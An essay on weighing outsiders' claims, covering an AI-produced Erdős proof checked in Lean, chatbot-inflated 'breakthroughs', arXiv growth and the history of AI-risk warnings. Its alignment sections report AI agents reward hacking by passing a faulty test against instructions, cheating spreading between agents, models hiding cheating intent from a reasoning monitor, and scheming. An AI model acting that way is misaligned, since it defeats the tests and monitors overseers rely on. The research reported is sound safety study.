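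A single success is not enough to establish a claim, even in a blind test. From 1927 Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed he could identify chemicals by a tiny delay in a magnetic field's effect on light passing through them. According to Langmuir, colleagues once gave Allison twenty or thirty solutions with secret labels, and he identified them all. The Californian chemist Wendell Latimer learned the method and announced that he had used it to find a new form of hydrogen. After he published, he could never get the method to work again, and he told Langmuir he had no idea why.

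## What changes when an outsider's claim can be checked cheaply?

The six signs of sound dissent and the author's credentials matter much less when a quick, decisive test is available. Suppose one claimed proof in 5,000 is right, roughly the estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if a doctorate multiplied the odds by 50, a proof by someone who had one would have only a 1% chance of being right. Passing a test that accepts every right proof and only one wrong proof in a million would raise the chance to 99.5%, even for an author with little schooling.

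### Three amateurs who passed a test

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude that was accurate to half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies. Navigators can find their longitude by comparing local time with the time at home, and each four minutes of difference is one degree, so a clock could be wrong by at most two minutes. John Harrison was a carpenter who taught himself to make clocks, and his fourth timekeeper was out by about 39 seconds on a 47-day voyage to Barbados in 1764. Nevil Maskelyne, one of the astronomers who measured the island's longitude for the test, favoured a rival method based on the Moon, but the result was clear anyway.

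The Board of Longitude, which judged the entries, at first paid Harrison only half the prize because one good watch did not show that other makers could produce more. Harrison felt cheated, but the Board's concern was reasonable. Another watchmaker's copy later worked well on James Cook's second voyage. Harrison had relied on experts long before the test. George Graham, a leading London clockmaker, lent him money, and fellows of the Royal Society supported his requests for funds.

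Michael Ventris was an architect with no degree in classics. In 1952 he concluded that Linear B, a script on clay tablets more than 3,000 years old from Crete and mainland Greece, recorded an early form of Greek. He and most specialists had expected another language. He built on the work of two American scholars: Alice Kober, who had shown that the words change their endings, and Emmett Bennett, who had organized the list of signs. John Chadwick, a Cambridge expert on early Greek, then helped him develop and publish the case.

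The best test came from a tablet that Ventris had not used. In 1953 the archaeologist Carl Blegen tried Ventris's sound values on it and read "ti-ri-po" beside a drawing of a three-legged cauldron. Other words came out as "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles", next to drawings of pots that matched. Wrong sound values would almost never produce so many matches. A few scholars remained unconvinced, but most soon accepted that the language was Greek.

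In November 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, found a 13-sided tile, now called the hat, that seemed to cover a flat surface without ever forming a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had been looking for a single tile like this for about fifty years. Smith cut copies out of card, but no number of copies can prove that a pattern never repeats. He contacted Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist in Canada, and they published a proof with two other specialists in March 2023. Anyone could cut out copies and see that the shape was promising, which probably helped a stranger's message get a serious answer.

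### One prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro

On 13 April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.4 Pro an unsolved problem. It was number 1196 on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model produced a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

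The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Each number n has a score of 1/(n log n), using the natural logarithm, and the set's total is the sum of these scores. The prime numbers have the highest total of any such set, about 1.64. In the 1960s Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that any excess of the total over 1 must shrink towards zero as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had lowered the proven upper limit for sets of large numbers to about 1.399.

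Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the method using random chains of numbers. Each chain starts at 1 and grows by repeated multiplication, so each number divides all the later ones. The set can therefore contain at most one number from the chain. With the right rule for choosing the multipliers, the chain passes through any large number n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n). Since the chain can hit the set only once, the probabilities for the numbers in the set add up to no more than 1, so the set's total cannot be much more than 1 either.

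Price could not judge the proof himself. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Lichtman calls the model's raw proof "quite poor" and says an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, then shortened it. Tao says everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves, while the model took a different route. Price and Barreto are two of the full paper's eight authors. The paper uses the method to settle several other questions.

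Price's part was smaller than Harrison's or Smith's, since he did not think of the method. He also did not have to overturn a consensus, because mathematicians agreed that the problem was open.

### What the check in Lean established

Lean is software that verifies proofs. Somebody writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before. A company called Math Inc. used its own AI system to write a version of the 1196 proof in this language, and that version passed the check.

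After that, nobody had to trust Price or the model. The Decoder reports that Barreto was about to join OpenAI, and another of the paper's authors lists the company as their affiliation. Such ties would be a reason for caution with most claims, but Lean gives the same result whoever pays the authors.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked. Lean also can't show that a result is new. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that AI had solved a different Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Passing the check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof, though Lichtman and Tao supplied that understanding for problem 1196. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős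 problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the former mathematician David Bessis worries that people learn little from proofs that only a computer can follow.

Price's success could have been one lucky result among many failed attempts. In the forum attached to Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao noted that people were running AI models on these problems thousands of times and reporting mostly the successes. He asked for repeat runs, and Arb Research sent him ten, made without internet searches. Eight produced a claimed proof. So the model probably wasn't just lucky, but the problem may have been unusually easy for it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 other open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, solved two of them (3%). People and AI systems have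 since solved more, and Epoch AI (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved since August.

Thomas Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people who cannot verify what their AI produces are posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages, which no human has read or will read. Price avoided this problem by finding people who could check his result.

### Breakthroughs that only a chatbot has confirmed

After long conversations with a chatbot, many other people have come to believe they have made a scientific breakthrough, often in physics. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, describes the typical case. The person has never published research in the field, and the theory combines several subjects and uses words such as "quantum", "fractal" and "recursive". The chatbot may have told the user that doubting the idea shows how good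 it is. If a chatbot praises nearly every idea its users bring, its praise has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

The post proposes three steps:

1. Give the theory to a different chatbot that has no memory of earlier conversations, and ask for a critical analysis without revealing whose theory it is. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. Turn the theory into a specific, measurable prediction, publish the prediction, then run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
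3. If the theory survives, write the shortest and clearest version possible and politely ask other people for feedback.

The post also warns people not to take the criticism back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away. The first step takes little effort, but two chatbots can miss the same errors, so it is better at catching bad ideas than at confirming good ones. The second step provides much stronger evidence. One commenter objected that it is too narrow, because scientists also do useful work without experiments, such as explaining existing results. That is true, but someone misled by a chatbot could easily use it as an excuse to skip the test. The post says the second step does not quite apply to pure mathematics, where a proof checker can do much of the same job.

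Another commenter thought chatbots were useful only for very easy tasks, tasks that don't need precision, or people who could have done the work themselves. Price's proof fits none of these cases. The post takes the more careful view that using a chatbot is no reason to dismiss an idea.

### When good writing stops being a sign

Clear, professional writing used to be some evidence of competence, because it took years of education to learn. Scott Aaronson's first warning sign of bad mathematics was that the authors had not used TeX. Anyone can now have a language model typeset a worthless proof. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Pro typeset its own proof with a version of TeX in about half an hour.

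Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, showed how easily a chatbot can make fringe physics sound authoritative. Two physicists chose ten papers on each of two subjects from viXra, an online archive of alternative theories. Choosing them took about ten hours per subject. Without retraining the model, their colleagues uploaded the papers to two customised versions of ChatGPT and told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra.

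The physicists then asked eleven questions and marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the customised versions generally scored 2 or less. One subject was the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists do not know whether a deeper law explains it. The customised chatbot answered that one does, and listed explanations based on knots, the golden ratio and the packing of spheres as if they supported each other. One of them gives 1/136.85, an error a reader could have caught by looking up the measured value, which is about 1/137.036 and known extremely precisely.

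The authors who are not physicists say they could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help. But nobody tested the answers on members of the public, and the chatbots had been told to mislead. The study therefore shows what someone could do with a deliberately misleading chatbot. Ordinary ChatGPT did fairly well on the same questions.

Price's proof was correct but badly written, so a reader who judged by the writing would have chosen one of the fringe answers, which were fluent but wrong.

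A long list of references is also weaker evidence than it used to be that an author has read the field. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that in 2025 alone, papers in four large collections cited almost 147,000 works that do not exist. They also estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv, the main online archive for physics and mathematics papers, got past its moderators, even though a reader can check a reference in seconds. An invented reference is a reason to check the rest of a paper, but it does not prove the main result wrong, since most of the affected papers contain only a few.

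### More papers at arXiv

In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 papers, a record and almost twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October it limited each person to two new submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the limit.

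The limit had so little visible effect partly because most authors were already within it. Contaldi (2026) found that the number of mathematics papers outside computer science more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and only 18% from authors each writing more. At most 23.5% of the September 2026 papers had an author who appeared on three or more that month, so a limit of two could not have affected the rest.

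These figures do not show that amateurs with chatbots are flooding arXiv, because the number of authors can rise without any newcomers. A professor who used to post one paper every two years and now posts two a year is more likely to appear in any given September. Single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Some of those authors may be outsiders, but others may be established researchers using AI for work they once shared with students. arXiv's records do not include career stage, so Contaldi could not tell them apart.

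Contaldi's paper is itself an example of an established researcher working this way. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, directed an AI model that did the analysis and wrote the first draft in less than four hours. Contaldi estimates the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

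## Did the warning about AI risk come from outsiders, and has it been proved right?

The warning that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe can't be checked quickly and conclusively, as a formal mathematical proof can. Mathematicians who helped to found computing raised the danger first, and leading AI researchers later took it up again. Supporters and critics often describe it as an outsiders' idea because the people best known for giving the warning early, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, worked outside AI research.

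### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951 Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory behind the modern computer, said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage. Turing thought that even if people could keep such machines in their place by turning off the power, humanity would still feel "greatly humbled". He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, saying that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

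In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at MIT, explained how people might lose control of machines. He pointed to checkers programs that could learn to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that people might understand what a fast machine was doing only after it had finished, too late to turn it off. He also worried about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal literally. A bottle factory set to produce as much as possible could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wanted. A machine trained on war games could win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend.

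I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". In 1965 he called this process an "intelligence explosion". At the time he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

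Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not simply against them. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this condition, but Gizmodo leaves it out, which makes Good sound more confident than he was.

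All three men were insiders, and they were not defying a consensus. The machines they described did not exist, and few computer scientists gave the danger much thought.

### The outsiders who developed the argument

Yudkowsky fits the strict definition of an outsider. He left school after eighth grade because of poor health and taught himself computer science, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprinted *New York Times* profile from 2025. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but came to think making one safe would be extremely hard.

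His argument starts from the idea that intelligence and kindness are separate, so a cleverer machine would not automatically care about people. Almost any goal also gives a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A powerful AI might therefore kill people without hating them, because it had another use for what they need to live. Good's intelligence explosion would make this worse, since people might have little time to correct a mistake.

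Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was an expert from another field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the argument more systematically. Brundage (2015), who reviewed it for the journal *Futures*, describes three parts, which cover how superintelligence might arise, why it would be dangerous and what people could do about it.

### What the critics said

Wiener had complained in 1960 that many people "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed a machine could never do anything its makers had not put into it. Later critics had several different objections:

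- In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote of the Singularity Institute's main idea that "I have not yet seen a clear logical argument" for it.
- In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in machine learning, compared the worry to fearing "overpopulation on Mars".
- In 2016 the philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, argued that people should not let "fear of very improbable negative outcomes" delay the benefits of AI.

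Ng's objection, about timing, has held up worst. Goertzel's was a fair request at the time, because Yudkowsky had spread his case over many essays. Bostrom's book partly met that request. Goertzel also accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence. Nobody has settled Agar's objection, which was about probability.

By then the warning also had a supporter at the centre of the field, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. More than 1,300 universities use the book, according to the author's note in Russell's *Human Compatible*. He began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. The next year he and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark wrote that the long-term effect of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Some researchers in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, discounted Russell because he had made his name with older methods.

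Two pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, at first played down the risk too. In May 2023 both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had little to gain professionally by saying their life's work might be dangerous, so their change of mind deserves some weight.

### Four claims in one warning

People who ask whether the warning has been proved right usually treat it as one claim, but it contains at least four:

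1. AI would become very capable within decades.
2. Such systems would be hard to align, meaning that people would struggle to make them do what their makers intend.
3. They would act against those intentions in practice.
4. The result could be human extinction.

Each claim in the warning needs its own evidence. Someone could be right that AI would become powerful but wrong that it would kill everybody, just as Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them.

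### AI became capable faster than most people expected

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, a better estimate would have been six to 18 months.

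Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's estimates. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

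Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most tasks by 2030. But he marks several of his own forecasts as failures, and most of his examples are numbers that anyone can check. He also agrees that AI has had little effect on employment or economic growth so far, as most forecasters had expected.

These forecasts are too recent to test the early warners directly, but they show that AI has become very capable. The warners' own dates were often wrong. In 1965, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000. "Within decades" is also a loose prediction, which makes it hard to prove wrong quickly. Still, many specialists in 2015 thought it was too soon to worry even on that timescale, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were closer to the truth on this question.

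### Alignment is hard, but perhaps not impossible

Training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, a second program read a model's written reasoning and could detect when the model was cheating on coding tasks. The researchers then penalised the model during training for the cheating the program detected. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

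*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with scheming, in which a model appears to follow a user's instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Behaviour related to scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, because the model no longer writes out the reasoning or has learned to phrase it innocently. Developers therefore can't assume that the problem has gone away when the signs disappear.

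This is good evidence that alignment is difficult with present methods. Yudkowsky goes further and thinks nobody is likely to manage it in time. That is much less certain, because a large experiment on cheating found in November 2026 that some models behave far better than others in the same situation.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

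Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Cheating then spread. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats helped but did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records also cheated.

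Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one set of teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and two after a second.

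Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that its training may partly explain this. However, good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid notes that in another group's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

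The experiments show that AI systems do act against explicit instructions, even when nobody has trained them to misbehave for the study. But the evidence is limited, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The instructions also forbade cheating while the automatic check rewarded it. In their written reasoning, the agents often justified cheating by saying that earlier cheats had been accepted. This behavior is close to Wiener's bottle factory, where a machine pursues the measure of success instead of what its owner wanted, and much further from an AI that plans to escape human control.

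### Why nobody has tested the extinction claim

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Nobody has built one, so people still being alive is not evidence against the claim. AI agents cheating on programming tests does not confirm it either, because those agents had no way to kill anyone. The decisive test would be to build a superintelligence, but if the claim is true, nobody would survive to record the result.

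Researchers can safely study parts of the argument, such as whether models resist being switched off or hide their abilities. The results can make extinction more or less plausible, but they cannot show how a much more capable system would behave or whether people could stop it.

If the other claims prove right, a reader should think extinction more likely, but how likely depends on the chance they gave the last step. Someone in 2015 might have given a 30% chance to AI becoming very capable in time, a 50% chance to alignment then proving hard, and, if both happened, a 50% chance to the systems acting against their makers' intentions. If all three happened, they might have given extinction a 20% chance of following. Multiplying the four gives 1.5%. If the first three claims turned out to be completely true, the chance of extinction would rise to 20%, about 13 times as high. But someone who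 had given the last step 1% would now be at 1%, and someone who had given it 90% would be at 90%. The evidence so far would not have settled their disagreement about the last step.

Real estimates differ almost as widely. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* writer that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him, while the writer put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10%.

### What Dylan Matthews admitted

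In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them were talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared the movement was abandoning the world's poorest people for speculation about a technology that did not exist. In 2026 he wrote that "it is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

He said his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and become hugely important. He did not say he should have accepted any particular estimate of the danger, and pointed out that the people he met in 2015 disagreed with one another about it. He still doubts some of their forecasts, such as economic growth of 30% a year, but now listens to the arguments for them.

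Matthews also explained that he had gone wrong by assuming computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for AI if it were such a big deal. That assumption is often sensible, but these groups had little reason to study a technology that might be decades away.

He now trusts the people who made these predictions much more. They deserve some extra trust on the pace of AI, but his examples are prone to survivorship bias. The people he names from the conference include Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of its AI model Claude, but he admits that he does not remember everyone he met. He also works for a foundation that funds research on AI risk, which gives him reasons to think well of the field, though his error about AI's importance is clear regardless.

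One reader, a long-time sceptic, replied that the AI safety community had been right, and even too pessimistic, about how fast AI would progress. But this reader saw little evidence that the community's work had made AI safer, and thought films such as *The Terminator* had already spread the basic idea. Others answered that the movement had helped staff government institutes and independent testing groups. Another reply suggested that early warnings might have made things worse by getting ambitious people interested in building AI. There is some evidence for this. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first major investor, and Sam Altman has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next.

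### Yudkowsky's failed predictions

Four years before Matthews's admission, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who was clever and had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself took the risk very seriously. He gave six examples, which he acknowledged were cherry-picked.

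Two predictions clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that the economy could then grow a hundred billion billion times larger in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, a view that better fits the enormous data centres behind today's AI. Garfinkel also says Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% by the early 2010s, when his arguments still had important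 gaps.

The fifth example is Yudkowsky's technical argument that an advanced AI would have to make consistent choices, because others could exploit inconsistent ones, and would therefore behave as if it were pursuing a fixed goal. Critics replied that almost any behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal, so this predicts very little. Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

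Defenders answered that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction and had since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. The 2001 forecast also came with the caveat that it was "only a guess". Some researchers still expect AI to improve very suddenly, so they did not accept that he had lost the 2008 debate. One defender argued that anyone who opens a new subject will make mistakes, and that cautious people have clean records partly because they never claim anything bold.

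That last point is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but not to adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about deference, and said he might drop the example about consistent choices. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. Several critics of the list agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident.

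Garfinkel and Matthews can both be right. Yudkowsky saw early that AI would matter enormously, which most people missed. That does not make the 99.5% figure reliable, just as being right about continental drift did not make Wegener right about Greenland.

### The early warners and the six signs

We can also score the people who warned about AI risk on the six signs of sound dissent, using the same marks as for Wegener and the others and what people could have known at the time.

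| Case | Mastery | New data | Prediction | Revision | Support | Account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No failure yet | Partly | Partly | 3 of 5 |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | 2 of 6 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Partly | No | Partly | No failure yet | Partly | Partly | 2 of 5 |

Wiener gets "partly" for new data because he could point to working checkers programs, though others had built them. Yudkowsky gets "partly" for revision because he gave up his plan to build superhuman AI quickly once he saw the danger, but did not become noticeably less certain. Bostrom gets "partly" for support because of Russell's support.

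Yudkowsky's score in 2008 is closer to cold fusion's 1½ than to Wegener's 3. Someone who used these signs then would have had little reason to believe him, although he was right about how important AI would become. He mainly lacked data, and nobody could collect much of it before capable AI systems existed.

Researchers have since gathered data on how AI systems misbehave, and many more specialists now take the warning seriously. The claim that AI systems act against instructions would score well today. The extinction claim would have more support from specialists but still no direct data, which Vaid's results can't provide.

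### Attention from companies and governments

The heads of AI companies have repeated parts of the warning, and governments have set up institutes to study it, which shows that the idea has become influential. Utah's legislature funded cold fusion, and Thabo Mbeki put Peter Duesberg on an advisory panel, but neither decision was evidence that the science was right.

Company leaders may also have mixed motives. They may sincerely fear what they are building, but by warning that a product could overpower humanity, they also advertise how powerful it is. Good wrote about human extermination in 1959, and Yudkowsky's institute is older than DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the companies can't have invented the danger as marketing, though some critics conclude that they did.

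Political attention can also disappear even if the evidence hasn't changed. By 2025 "doomer" had become an insult in Washington, according to DT Next, and the Trump administration wanted to speed up AI. Anyone who treated official concern as proof of the danger would have had to conclude that AI had become safer.

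## Are those who dismiss AI risk now the dissenters?

People who dismiss AI risk are dissenters only if the great majority of AI researchers accept it. Surveys show no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, although many researchers think one is possible. At least half of the researchers who answered the best-known survey gave AI some chance of causing extinction, but far more of them disagree that extinction is nearly certain.

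### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts ran that survey in 2023 and asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who got this question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some gave very high figures.

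Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of about 20,000 researchers on the invitation list. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that the median would still be 5% even if the dropouts were the least worried people. That answers the concern about dropouts but not about people like Dietterich who never began, and only 2,778 researchers, about 14% of those on the list, took part.

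*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the 2023 result. Only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024 named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most about AI. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher, and 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

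Both surveys could be right. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. The 3% also leaves out closely related answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) lists existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), which add up to about 10%, or less if some answers fell into two categories. Only about 5% of the 99,516 people on the invitation list completed this survey, which is a weakness of its sample.

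In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of AI experts agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the term for Yudkowsky's point that a machine with almost any goal would resist shutdown. The least worried experts also knew least about such ideas. Reading the arguments might make them worry more, but the pattern could also arise because people go on to study subjects they find convincing, just as people who know the vocabulary of astrology are likelier to believe in it.

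Experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that such a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then.

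*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this without expecting extinction, for example to protect jobs.

Some people inside the companies give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several, including more than 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people chose to speak out, so they may not be typical. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer before anyone had spoken was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

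Researchers' answers vary too widely for either "AI will probably kill us" or "AI cannot kill us" to be a consensus. They come closest to agreeing that the danger deserves some attention.

### Both sides feel outnumbered

A sceptic can easily see the warning about AI risk as the establishment's view. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, says AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Latent Space reported that when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, one of the company's leaders said that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most tasks, had arrived.

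Those who warn of the danger see companies that keep building AI and a government that will not stop them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown, and that the president said "whoever wins AI, wins". But those giving the warnings do have an audience. In the five polls Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, one of his posts had 24 million views within days.

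Both sides can therefore use the Galileo gambit equally well, so it can't help anyone choose between them. A history of being right against the majority doesn't show who is right either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, which most of their colleagues had once neglected. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that the fear of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous".

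### Doubts about what AI can do

Some sceptics doubt that today's methods can produce very capable AI. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, is an insider. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist who works on computers and language, come from neighbouring fields. Several of their claims were specific enough to check.

In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. His reason was that no text explains something so obvious. By 2023 ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly.

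LeCun also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of containing a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance of producing n pieces without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, that is 37% for 1,000 pieces and about 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if a model cannot notice and correct a mistake. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

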